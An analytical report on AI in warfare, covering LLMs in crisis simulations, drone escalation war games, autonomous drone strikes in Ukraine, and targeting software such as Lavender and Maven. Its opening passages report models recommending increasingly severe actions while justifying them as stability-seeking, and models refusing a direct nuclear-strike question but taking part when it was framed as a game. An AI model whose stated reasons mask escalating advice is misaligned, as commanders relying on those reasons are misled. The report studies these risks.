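The best recent comparison with human players is *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026). Six models and groups of MBA students received the same briefings and options in four simulations, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Both students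 and models took more severe actions in the second round, and the rise was largest for Gemini and Claude. Yet the models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, so a commander who read only the reasons might not notice that the advice was becoming more aggressive.

### What role-play leaves out

None of these models was controlling a weapon. The software that tells a drone when to fire may be a short fixed rule, nothing like a chatbot, so these simulations provide almost no evidence about how two swarms would interact. They are more relevant to decision-support systems, which propose courses of action to commanders. But a fielded system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. Developers also replace their models every few months, so results for one version may not hold for the next.

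Players may also treat a simulation as a game. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Human players have the same problem, since nobody dies if they choose badly. It is therefore uncertain whether Payne's models would recommend nuclear strikes to a real government, or whether his rules would have made people just as reckless.

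These researchers also did not study what happens when a person receives the model's advice. An officer might immediately dismiss a proposal for a nuclear threat, or come to see such threats as normal after reading several. A better experiment would put officers through the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and compare their decisions.

### When human judgement helps

Having a few minutes to decide is not enough to prevent a mistake. Brzezinski expected the president to have three to seven, Petrov took about five, and the captain of the *Vincennes* had almost four. The captain, however, was in the middle of a battle and thought he might lose his ship if he waited. He relied on his crew's reports about the aircraft, some of which were wrong. Brzezinski and Petrov were not under fire, and both could find out whether separate sensors had detected the same missiles. Waiting was also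 less dangerous for a government that trusted its ability to launch a second strike.

Under those conditions, the evidence supports two human abilities as safeguards. People can ask whether an attack makes sense given what they know about the enemy's aims and plans, and they can doubt a system for reasons that nobody programmed into it. Petrov did both, though he is a single case. The experiment with cadets gives some reason to think that officers can learn to doubt a system in this way. The evidence for reluctance to kill and willingness to make concessions as safeguards is weaker, because it rests on Petrov's own account, a few crises that ended well and simulations whose rules rewarded escalation.

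Armed forces can make these abilities more useful by giving operators a second source of information, asking for their judgement before showing them the machine's, and making weapons hold fire unless someone approves. None of this helps when an exchange of fire lasts only seconds. In that case, people can affect the outcome only through decisions they made earlier, such as where to send the weapons and what the weapons may shoot at without approval.

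## Do uncrewed weapons make a first strike more tempting?

For a government that plans a war deliberately, the main questions are also where to send weapons and what they may attack. Altmann and Sauer expect uncrewed weapons to make such wars more likely, partly because leaders use force more readily when none of their own crews are at risk. Researchers have tested this idea with war games and surveys. A related fear is that autonomous weapons could find and destroy a country's nuclear forces, leaving it unable to retaliate. The evidence on this comes mainly from physics, arithmetic and a few recent attacks.

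### A war game with drones for everyone

Altmann and Sauer cite a war game that CNAS held in October 2015 and described the next year in *Game of Drones*. It had four teams of six to eight people from armed forces, universities, think tanks and the press. Two teams played major powers, one a minor power and one a non-state armed group. Each team faced each of the others twice, for a total of 12 scenarios that ranged from territorial disputes to foreign interventions. Teams had 20 minutes to decide each move and could combine drones with ordinary forces, using only existing technology.

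The state teams sent drones on missions they might not have given a pilot, such as spying over a rival's territory. One major power used drones to join a conflict for which it had little political will. Teams also shot down their rivals' drones without hesitation, since they expected little backlash. They were less successful at escorting drones out of their airspace, because they didn't know how to communicate with the operators.

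The game shows that people think of more ways to use force when they have drones. It is weaker evidence that they use more force overall, because no team played any scenario without them. Sending a drone also suggested hesitation, which was a drawback for teams that wanted to look determined. In a maritime dispute, one team preferred a crewed patrol plane because a rival that interfered with it would more clearly be the aggressor.

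In a survey experiment for CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017), American experts, the American public and the Indian public were all more willing to send a drone into a contested area than a crewed aircraft (Schulman 2018, *Weird Birds*). But someone who prefers a drone strike to a piloted one may still prefer no strike at all. Schulman describes another survey in which Americans favoured uncrewed force over crewed force, without clear signs that they wanted more force in total. They preferred crewed aircraft when the risk to civilians was high.

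### Losing a drone or losing a crew

Drones might also make a crisis less dangerous once it has begun, because a government that loses a machine has less to avenge. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this with 28 people who had military experience. They formed seven teams, each playing planners at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia had just shot down an American reconnaissance plane over an American ally's territory. Four teams, chosen at random, learned that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

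All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. The sample is small, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, there was a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3 per cent, that all three would be randomly assigned the crewed plane.

The drone teams joked about their loss, and one agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later drones or a show of force.

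The other teams were reacting to four deaths as well as to the loss of a crewed plane. To separate these effects, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

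American officers may not be typical, however. In the CNAS survey, American respondents were also more likely to escalate over a crewed aircraft than over a drone, but Schulman reports that Indian respondents' desire to retaliate depended far less on whether the aircraft had a crew. A government that shoots down another country's drone expecting American-style restraint could therefore badly misjudge the response.

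### Iran's shooting down of a Global Hawk

Some real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The best-known case is from 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Relations were already tense because President Trump had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump gave the same reason, saying a person on board would have made "a big, big difference".

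But Trump said the next day that he had stopped strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that 150 people would die. He thought this disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He might have gone ahead if the estimate had been lower.

Presidents have also held back after losing crews. Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in 1962, and North Korea shot down another in 1969, killing 31 Americans. The United States considered strikes both times, but neither Kennedy nor Nixon ordered any. Lin-Greenberg's players acted as military planners advising a commander, so the games may exaggerate how much a crew's death changes what a president does.

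### More clashes that stay small

Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Both effects occur because a government that doesn't mind losing an aircraft will send it into danger more often and retaliate less when it is lost.

Whether war becomes more likely overall depends on the size of each effect. Along a disputed border, the yearly risk of war is roughly

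flights × chance that a flight is lost to enemy fire × chance that a loss leads to war.

Suppose a state sends 10 crewed flights a year, its rival shoots down 2 per cent of them, and one loss in 10 leads to war. The risk of war is 2 per cent a year. The state then switches to drones, and only one loss in 100 leads to war. But it now sends 40 flights because no pilot is in danger, and the rival shoots down 10 per cent of them because it expects little retaliation. The risk of war doubles to 4 per cent a year, although each loss is a tenth as likely to cause one. If the state sent 10 drone flights instead of 40, the risk would be 1 per cent.

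Lin-Greenberg's experiments mainly concern the last factor. Nobody has good figures for the other two, although another of his war games suggests that states are more willing to shoot at drones. Restraint may also weaken if a rival keeps shooting drones down. Lin-Greenberg expects harsher responses in that case, especially from a state with few drones.

These studies offer little evidence about a large surprise attack. The missions in *Game of Drones* were mostly small, and Lin-Greenberg studied how people react to losing their own aircraft. If a swarm sinks warships or destroys missile launchers, the victim has strong reason to retaliate whether or not the attacker risked a crew. Against a nuclear power, keeping crews safe matters much less than whether the attack could destroy the forces that would retaliate.

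### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest of those forces to find. Radio waves and light don't travel far in seawater, so an attacker mostly has to listen for them. Underwater drones could wait in a passage that submarines have to use, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and report each one that came through. A drone could also follow a submarine from its port until the order to attack came.

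Following a missile submarine takes speed and endurance. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, compares the largest underwater drones. The American Orca has a speed of 15 kilometres an hour and a range of 12,000 kilometres, so it would run out of energy after 33 days at that speed. China is testing two designs about 40 metres long, with a claimed speed of 37 kilometres an hour and a range of 18,500 kilometres. They would last 21 days at that speed, and probably less, because range usually falls at high speed. Missile submarines often patrol for more than two months. They can also outrun an Orca, although doing so makes them noisier.

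If the attacker loses contact with a submarine, the area to search quickly becomes very large. Suppose the submarine leaves port undetected and travels quietly at 10 kilometres an hour. After five days it could be anywhere within 1,200 kilometres. If half of that circle is sea, the area to search is about 2.3 million square kilometres. A drone that also moves at 10 kilometres an hour, and can hear the submarine up to 5 kilometres away on either side, covers 2,400 square kilometres a day. The attacker would need more than 900 drones to search the whole area in one day, and the submarine could meanwhile move into water they had already searched. A drone that found it would have to report either by surfacing to send a radio message or by using sound, which carries little data and might give the drone away.

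Recent assessments disagree about how long this protection will last. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, considered several technologies, including quantum sensors, satellites and AI, and found that only AI that processes passive sonar data improved detection. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's own noise. Sanchez considers the improvement gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. *AI, drone ships and new sensors could leave submarines with few places to hide in the ocean*, from City St George’s, predicts that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies.

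The answer probably differs between coastal waters and the open ocean. China is developing a network called Transparent Ocean, which would use AI to combine data from seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites. Horowitz expects it to threaten American submarines near China, but doubts that AI will make whole oceans transparent, because communicating under water is difficult. American missile submarines don't need to enter the Taiwan Strait, so they could stay hidden even if the strait became too dangerous for other submarines.

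China's own missile submarines are in a worse position. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, they are far noisier than American and Russian ones, and in a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters, out of range of most of the United States. China keeps only one of its six on patrol at a time. A submarine in port is a fixed target, and underwater drones may already be able to reach one. Strachan reports that in December 2025 Ukraine claimed to have attacked a Russian submarine at its berth in Novorossiysk with an underwater drone, though it was not one of Russia's nuclear missile submarines. A Chinese planner could therefore agree with everything in Sanchez's article and still worry about a first strike.

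### Mobile launchers and radars

Mobile missile launchers are large lorries that survive by moving and hiding. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets SAR Electro Optical and AI Fusion* argues that satellites are making this harder. Radar satellites work through cloud and darkness, and optical ones can then identify what the radar has detected.

Autonomous drones could remove another obstacle, the delay between finding a launcher and hitting it. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the satellite found it. A drone already overhead that can attack whatever it finds avoids most of this delay. But the cancelled American munition that was supposed to hunt for launchers would have searched only 33 square miles, about 85 square kilometres. If the launchers could be anywhere in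 500,000 square kilometres, searching the area once would take almost 6,000 such weapons. They would also have to get past air defences, and would miss any launcher in a tunnel.

Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 is the best recent test. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence and had smuggled attack drones into the country. It claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, according to CSIS. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves and only tens in the waves that followed. This was a great success in a conventional war, but by Israel's own figures about two-thirds of the launchers survived. If those launchers had carried nuclear missiles, the attack would have been a disaster for Israel.

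A disarming strike has to be almost perfect. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each result is independent, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰).

CSIS also modelled an American nuclear attack on China in the 2030s. If China's mobile launchers were on high alert, at most 22 would survive, carrying fewer than 30 working warheads. Far fewer would survive an attack in peacetime, when they sit in known bases. These losses result mainly from accurate nuclear warheads and from how China bases its missiles, not from drones. CSIS still considers a disarming strike very difficult, partly because the United States would have to hold back warheads to deter Russia.

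The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could make a nuclear counterforce strike feasible in the 2030s by speeding up the design and production of satellites, weapons and missile defences. Part of the forecast already looks too cautious. Pimpale expected that in the early 2030s AI would complete tasks that take a person several days, and by late 2026 models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the plan calls for about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survive the strike. The attacker would have to build and launch them, and the other side could dig tunnels and make decoys in the meantime.

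Radars and antennas are much easier to attack. They are large, fragile and usually stay in one place, so a drone can fly to known coordinates. In March 2026 the defence news site TWZ described a concerted Iranian effort to hit missile-defence radars with missiles and drones (*Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*). Countries in the region claimed to have intercepted most of the weapons, but some got through. However, destroying a radar leaves the victim's missiles intact and may make a frightened government more likely to use them.

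### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Bombers are the only nuclear forces that small drones have destroyed in large numbers. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with drones it had hidden in lorries. CEPA's *Ukraine Attack The Spider’s Web Still Needs Humans* explains that remotely triggered mechanisms opened the roofs of the cargo cabins and released the drones so close to the bases that Russian air defences had no time to respond. Ten years earlier, in *Game of Drones*, an armed group also hid explosive drones in advance to get around its enemy's surveillance.

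Accounts differ on how autonomous the drones were. American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* (2025) describes 117 remote-controlled drones with operators miles away. TechUkraine's *Operation Pavutyna* (2025) calls them AI-driven and says their software was reportedly trained on old bombers in a Ukrainian museum. The SBU's own statement, which TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) quotes but could not confirm, describes a combination of AI and manual control. It says some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route by themselves, and that their warheads went off when they reached "a specifically designated target". If that is right, people chose the targets and the software only completed the attack, so the drones were semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

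Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) puts the number destroyed at about 12: seven Tu-95MS long-range bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium-range bombers and a cargo plane. All were at two bases, Belaya and Olenya. The attack failed at a third base, Ukrainka, because the munitions exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). Russia had an estimated 52 Tu-95MS bombers, so it lost about 13 per cent of them. CSIS cites a far higher estimate, that Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers, which excludes those already unfit to fly.

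Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Five days later it launched a large missile and drone attack on Ukraine, which it called retaliation, but it had been bombing Ukrainian cities for years. TWZ relayed reports that Russia had put intact aircraft or decoys where the destroyed ones had stood. TWZ also expected Russia to spread its bombers across more bases, which would make them harder to hit but less useful against Ukraine.

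The attack proves that cheap drones can destroy nuclear-capable bombers parked in the open, even thousands of kilometres from the front. It is poor evidence about how a nuclear power would react to an attack on its deterrent. The two countries were already at war, and some of the bombers were carrying conventional missiles for use against Ukraine. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to think that the drones were clearing the way for a nuclear strike. The attack also left Russia's land-based missiles and submarines untouched. If American drones had done the same damage during a crisis, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether the United States would attack those missiles and submarines next.

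### When nobody chose the target

Almost all of this evidence concerns drones whose targets people had chosen, but some of it should apply to autonomous weapons too. An autonomous aircraft has no crew to avenge, so losing one should provoke about as much anger as losing a Predator drone. That could change if armed forces came to depend on such weapons, for example a swarm that guards a coast.

The restraint in these cases also came from people who had time to think. Lin-Greenberg's teams argued for half an hour, and Trump had time to ask how many Iranians would die. Weapons programmed to return fire would respond to the loss of a drone before anyone could decide that the loss didn't matter.

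The evidence is least useful for attacks that an autonomous weapon carries out on a target nobody specifically chose. CNAS noted that a government can already disown a drone's actions by claiming to have lost contact with it. Autonomy makes that excuse more believable, so a government might take greater risks, hoping its rival will accept it. But the rival may not accept it, since American experts in the experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg wanted more retaliation for a fatal accident when the weapon used AI. Researchers could test this directly by rerunning the Katunia game with an attack on American forces, telling some teams that a remote pilot chose the target and others that the weapon's software did.

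Letting software choose the targets is also a military risk in a planned strike on nuclear forces. Russia already lays tyres across the wings of its bombers to confuse weapons that compare camera images with stored ones. Decoys exploit the same weakness. Suppose an attacker sends 200 autonomous drones against 100 launchers and 300 decoys, and the software can't tell them apart. Even if every drone hits a different target, they will destroy only about 50 launchers, leaving about 50 able to fire.

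## How far have decisions already passed from people to machines?

In 2001 Adams expected people to keep deciding whether to go to war, but machines to take over most decisions during it. Two attacks in Ukraine partly test this forecast, because software apparently chose the targets in both. Israel and the United States have used software to propose targets far faster than analysts could, with a person approving each one. How well the forecast has held up depends on which decisions are being considered.

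### Four decisions in one attack

An attack involves at least four decisions. The first is whether to use force. The second is which area and what class of target to attack, such as vehicles near a certain bridge. The third is which individual target to hit, such as the second truck in a column. The fourth is when to strike it.

With an ordinary remotely piloted drone, people make all four decisions. The commander usually makes the first two and the pilot makes the others. Taking soldiers off the battlefield does not change this. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the machines remotely.

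Many drones that carry AI also change little about who decides. The pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the software steers the drone into it. Steering isn't one of the four decisions, so the Pentagon would class the drone as semi-autonomous. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Russia and Ukraine had until recently used machine vision on a large scale only in this way.

### Why jamming removes the pilot

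The pilot of a small attack drone watches video from its camera and sends commands back by radio. Both armies use jammers to drown out these commands with noise, and a jammer beside the target becomes more effective as the drone approaches. In the simplest case, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the target and the jammer is as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals at equal strength. At 500 metres from the target, it is 19 times closer to the jammer than to the pilot, so the noise is 361 times stronger than the commands. The pilot therefore tends to lose control in the last seconds, when a small steering error means a miss.

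Software that takes over from the pilot for the last 100 to 1,000 metres solves this problem. It also helps when the pilot is tired, frightened or badly trained (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, found that the software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Even so, only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine acquired in 2024 had AI guidance.

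Jamming creates pressure to automate the choice of target only when it cuts the pilot's link beyond the range at which the drone's software can recognise targets. CSIS puts that range in combat at about 1 kilometre on average, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. A pilot who loses the link 500 metres from a truck has time to choose it as the target first, but one who loses the link 5 kilometres away never sees the truck. The attacker then has to give up, use a drone that trails a cable, or let the software choose the target.

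Deliberately cutting the link also makes drones harder to detect, because many detectors find them by their radio transmissions. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported that Russia's new autonomous drones might escape such early warning. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said the same drones could complete attacks through heavy jamming and reach targets far behind the front, according to Novinky's *Rusové v Záporoží hromadně nasadili autonomní drony s AI*. Ukraine also has reason to automate because it has far fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to keep them out of direct combat.

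Russia has responded to jamming by removing people from target selection in the V2U, but people still choose targets for the Lancet, a widely used loitering munition. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets, and people at a ground station pick one and send its coordinates to the Lancet. One operator said he could switch on an AI feature for the final approach that "takes over and does the job". The V2U, by contrast, has no parts through which an operator could control it.

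### The test near Bakhmut

Software on Kargu-2 drones may already have chosen people to attack in Libya's civil war, though the drone's maker disputes this. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, made a more direct claim about Ukraine in an interview published by *New Scientist* on 10 June 2026. He described a test in about mid-2024 in which ten small quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator mode", cut their radio links, searched an area with onboard AI and attacked what they found. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as Tom's Hardware reports. Piloted drones that went to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

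Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. If the account is right, people decided to attack and chose the area and the class of target, while the software chose which soldiers to strike and when. The class of target was so broad that it covered anything the software recognised as military.

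Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. He is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

The people who ran the test could not have watched it, because the drones had no communication links, so they inferred the result from what later flights saw. That is reasonable evidence that the drones hit something, but soldiers near Chasiv Yar could also have died from shells or other drones. If the drones did kill the two soldiers and destroy the truck, using one drone for each, the other seven hit nothing that the later flights found. Kokhanovskyy's promise that everything in the area would be dead was therefore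 probably sales talk.

Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. Ukraine has bought thousands of AI-guided drones, which would be hard to reconcile with a ban that broad, so the actual rule is probably narrower. If the test took place, Ukrainian practice had gone beyond the declared policy by 2024, and outsiders had no way to know.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

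The evidence for Russia's strike on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station is much better. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a large model aeroplane, exploded near the station, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* published the results of the Ukrainian investigation on 24 August, after its reporters examined some of the wreckage.

Officials said that Russia had been testing its AI-equipped Molniya drones in the area since May, and Ukrainian units said they had shot down the first ones in late June. The units found the drones hard to detect and said that Russia typically launched up to ten at a time, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026).

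Meduza lists several reasons the investigators had for calling the drone autonomous. It flew in a group of about six drones, which transmitted nothing and had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They carried Nvidia's Jetson Orin module, which costs a few hundred dollars. The module's data was not encrypted, and experts found in it images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code listing the kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack.

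Of these findings, only the code indicates that the software was meant to choose a target. Radio silence alone would be weak evidence that no operator was steering, because a drone can receive commands without transmitting. The missing antennas are stronger evidence, since an operator can't steer a drone that has no antenna. But a drone with no operator might just fly to fixed coordinates, as many missiles do.

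According to the Ukrainian account, operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software, which had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, selected a target. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded beside it, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

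The investigation drew on several experts and officials and on physical evidence, so it doesn't depend on one witness. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. The main weakness is that the newspaper did not show the drone that killed the three civilians. The two wrecks the reporters photographed came from other drones in the attack. The investigators were also all Ukrainian, and Ukraine is at war with the country they were investigating.

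Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three were the first people Russia had killed without a person in the loop. The experts are probably right in that nobody could have stopped the drone after launch. But the software seems to have decided much less here than near Bakhmut, because people picked the petrol station and the software only had to find a tank there. The three victims died because the software steered badly.

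Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that nobody intended these deaths, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Nobody intends the deaths caused by an artillery shell that misses, either. The operators did choose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and a better algorithm might have caused a larger explosion. But they gave up the chance to see people sheltering nearby and turn the drone away.

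Ukraine is running similar trials. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were testing AI in Crimea that selects targets by itself. Nobody has reported any deaths from those attacks.

### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Software has influenced far more attacks by proposing targets for people to approve than by selecting targets without approval. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, the recently retired head of the Israeli armed forces, said that intelligence officers used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year and that a newer system had produced 100 in a day. Israel said it attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza, about 430 a day, during the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. One of its systems, the Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures as targets.

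A second system, Lavender, assessed people. In an investigation published by the magazine *+972* in April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak had marked 37,000 people as suspects. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. Commanders then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

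At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about 26 working days. If each name took an hour, 20 officers would need about 231 working days. A list that was 90 per cent correct would contain about 3,700 people marked by mistake. Checking that each target was a man would identify the women among them but almost none of the other mistakes.

The Israeli armed forces dispute this account. They said they did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. They also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful to attack. The six officers were anonymous, and the armed forces had an obvious interest in denying their claims, so outsiders can't determine which account is right. In both accounts a person approved every attack,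 but they differ on whether that person had examined the evidence.

The officers also described decisions that people kept. Lavender largely determined whose names were on the list, but commanders set the score above which it marked someone as a militant, and lowering that score made the list longer. Commanders also limited how many civilians an attack on a junior militant could kill, and the officers put that limit at 15 or 20 in the first weeks. A separate program alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, and people then ordered the attack.

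### American targeting in 2025 and 2026

The main American system is Maven, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and marks possible targets. In 2024 researchers at Georgetown University described how one army headquarters, the 18th Airborne Corps, used it in exercises. About 20 people could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to decide whether to attack or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people shared these decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users, according to the head of the agency that runs much of it.

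The Iran war was Maven's largest test. The United States said it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that Maven, which by then included Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that is not how long anyone spent on each decision. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets in the weeks before the war, and several teams could work at once. Software may also have sped up finding and sorting targets, and people may have used the time saved to check them. We cannot tell from the number of strikes alone which of these happened.

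The armed forces say that people stayed in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said in March that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and that AI could reduce work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Small Wars Journal also describes current American practice as one in which AI helps to detect, identify and rank targets and a person decides whether to attack. But Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate" levels of human judgement. Small Wars Journal calls this too vague, particularly for battles with heavy jamming, and says the Pentagon should specify when commanders may take people out of the loop.

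In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an operation linked to Iran had used Claude, its commercial AI model, to help target American naval forces (Basu 2026, *Anthropic report*).

### Which decisions have moved

The table sets out who or what made each decision, taking the most detailed account of each case at face value.

| Case | Whether to use force | Area and class of target | Individual target | When to strike |
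|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone with AI guidance | People | People | Pilot | Pilot |
| Test near Bakhmut, 2024 | People | People, very broadly | Software | Software |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | People | People, down to one petrol station | Software | Software |
| Lavender, according to the officers | People | People, by setting the score | Software, with brief approval | People, after an alert |
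| American strikes on Iran, 2026 | People | People | Software proposed some, people approved | People |

People made the first two decisions in every case. Software made the third and fourth entirely on its own in only a few publicly known attacks, one of which was reported by a single witness. The total is probably higher, since Russia has also used the V2U drone, and a drone without a link to an operator leaves little evidence of whether a person or software chose its target. Such attacks must still account for a tiny share of the millions of drones that the two sides have launched.

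Adams was right that the choice of individual targets would be the first decision to pass from people to machines, but the causes differ from case to case. The weapons used near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia were no faster than piloted drones, and only about ten were used in one attack and six in the other, so a pilot with a working link could have controlled each one. These cases fit Gentry's doubts about networked war better, because people lost control when the radio links became unreliable. The Israeli and American systems fit Adams more closely. Sensors and intercepted communications produced more data than any staff could read, so armed forces used software to process it.

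The cases offer less support for Adams's idea that nobody would choose the change. Somebody switched on "Terminator mode", and Israeli commanders reportedly authorised officers to rely on Lavender after seeing test results. Drift without a deliberate choice is more likely once such a setting exists. Small Wars Journal warns that a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after an army buys it, and that commanders under pressure may routinely remove people from decisions before anyone changes the rules.

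### Approving a target without understanding it

An officer can approve a target without knowing why the software proposed it. To judge the proposal, the officer needs evidence other than the software's score, enough time to weigh it, and the freedom to reject the proposal. The officers who described Lavender lacked at least the evidence and the time. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people in their position would accept many wrong proposals, although training might reduce the number.

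The rate at which officers reject a system's proposals would be a useful measure. Suppose that a system is wrong in 10 per cent of its proposals and officers reject 1 per cent of all proposals. Even if every rejection is justified, they have caught only one mistake in ten. A high rate would not prove that the officers were judging well, since they might be rejecting sound proposals, but a very low one would show that their approval added little. Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published such a figure. Without it, when a government says that a person makes the final decision, the public knows who is responsible but cannot tell whether anyone checked the proposals.

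Whether a short review is a real safeguard or a formality can depend on the type of target. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a vehicle on a video screen is a rocket launcher, because the officer can see it. It is far too little time to decide whether a man belongs to an armed group when the evidence is a pattern in years of telephone records.

### Starting, widening and ending a war

There is no public evidence that software has decided to start, widen or end a war. Political leaders chose to attack Iran in 2026, and to invade Gaza and Ukraine. People have also had a great deal of influence during all three wars, although Adams thought they might have little once a war had begun. Leaders have chosen which cities to attack, negotiated ceasefires and broken them.

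Targeting software can still affect such decisions indirectly. In earlier campaigns in Gaza, the Israeli air force eventually ran out of targets. At the old rate of 50 a year, analysts would have needed a decade to find 500 targets, and at the pace of late 2023 the air force would have used them up in little more than a day. A government that runs short has to pause, send in troops or attack less important targets, and each of these options forces ministers to discuss whether to go on. When software refills the list every night, the bombing can continue without that discussion. The length of the war in Gaza probably had mainly other causes, including the government's aim of destroying Hamas and the hostages Hamas held. But a shortage of targets had helped limit earlier campaigns, and no minister had to decide to remove that limit.

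## Can limits on autonomous weapons be agreed and checked?

Altmann and Sauer want governments to ban the deployment and use of autonomous weapons by treaty, to keep decisions from passing to machines. Such a treaty would work only if rivals accepted it and could check each other's compliance.

### A ban on a practice

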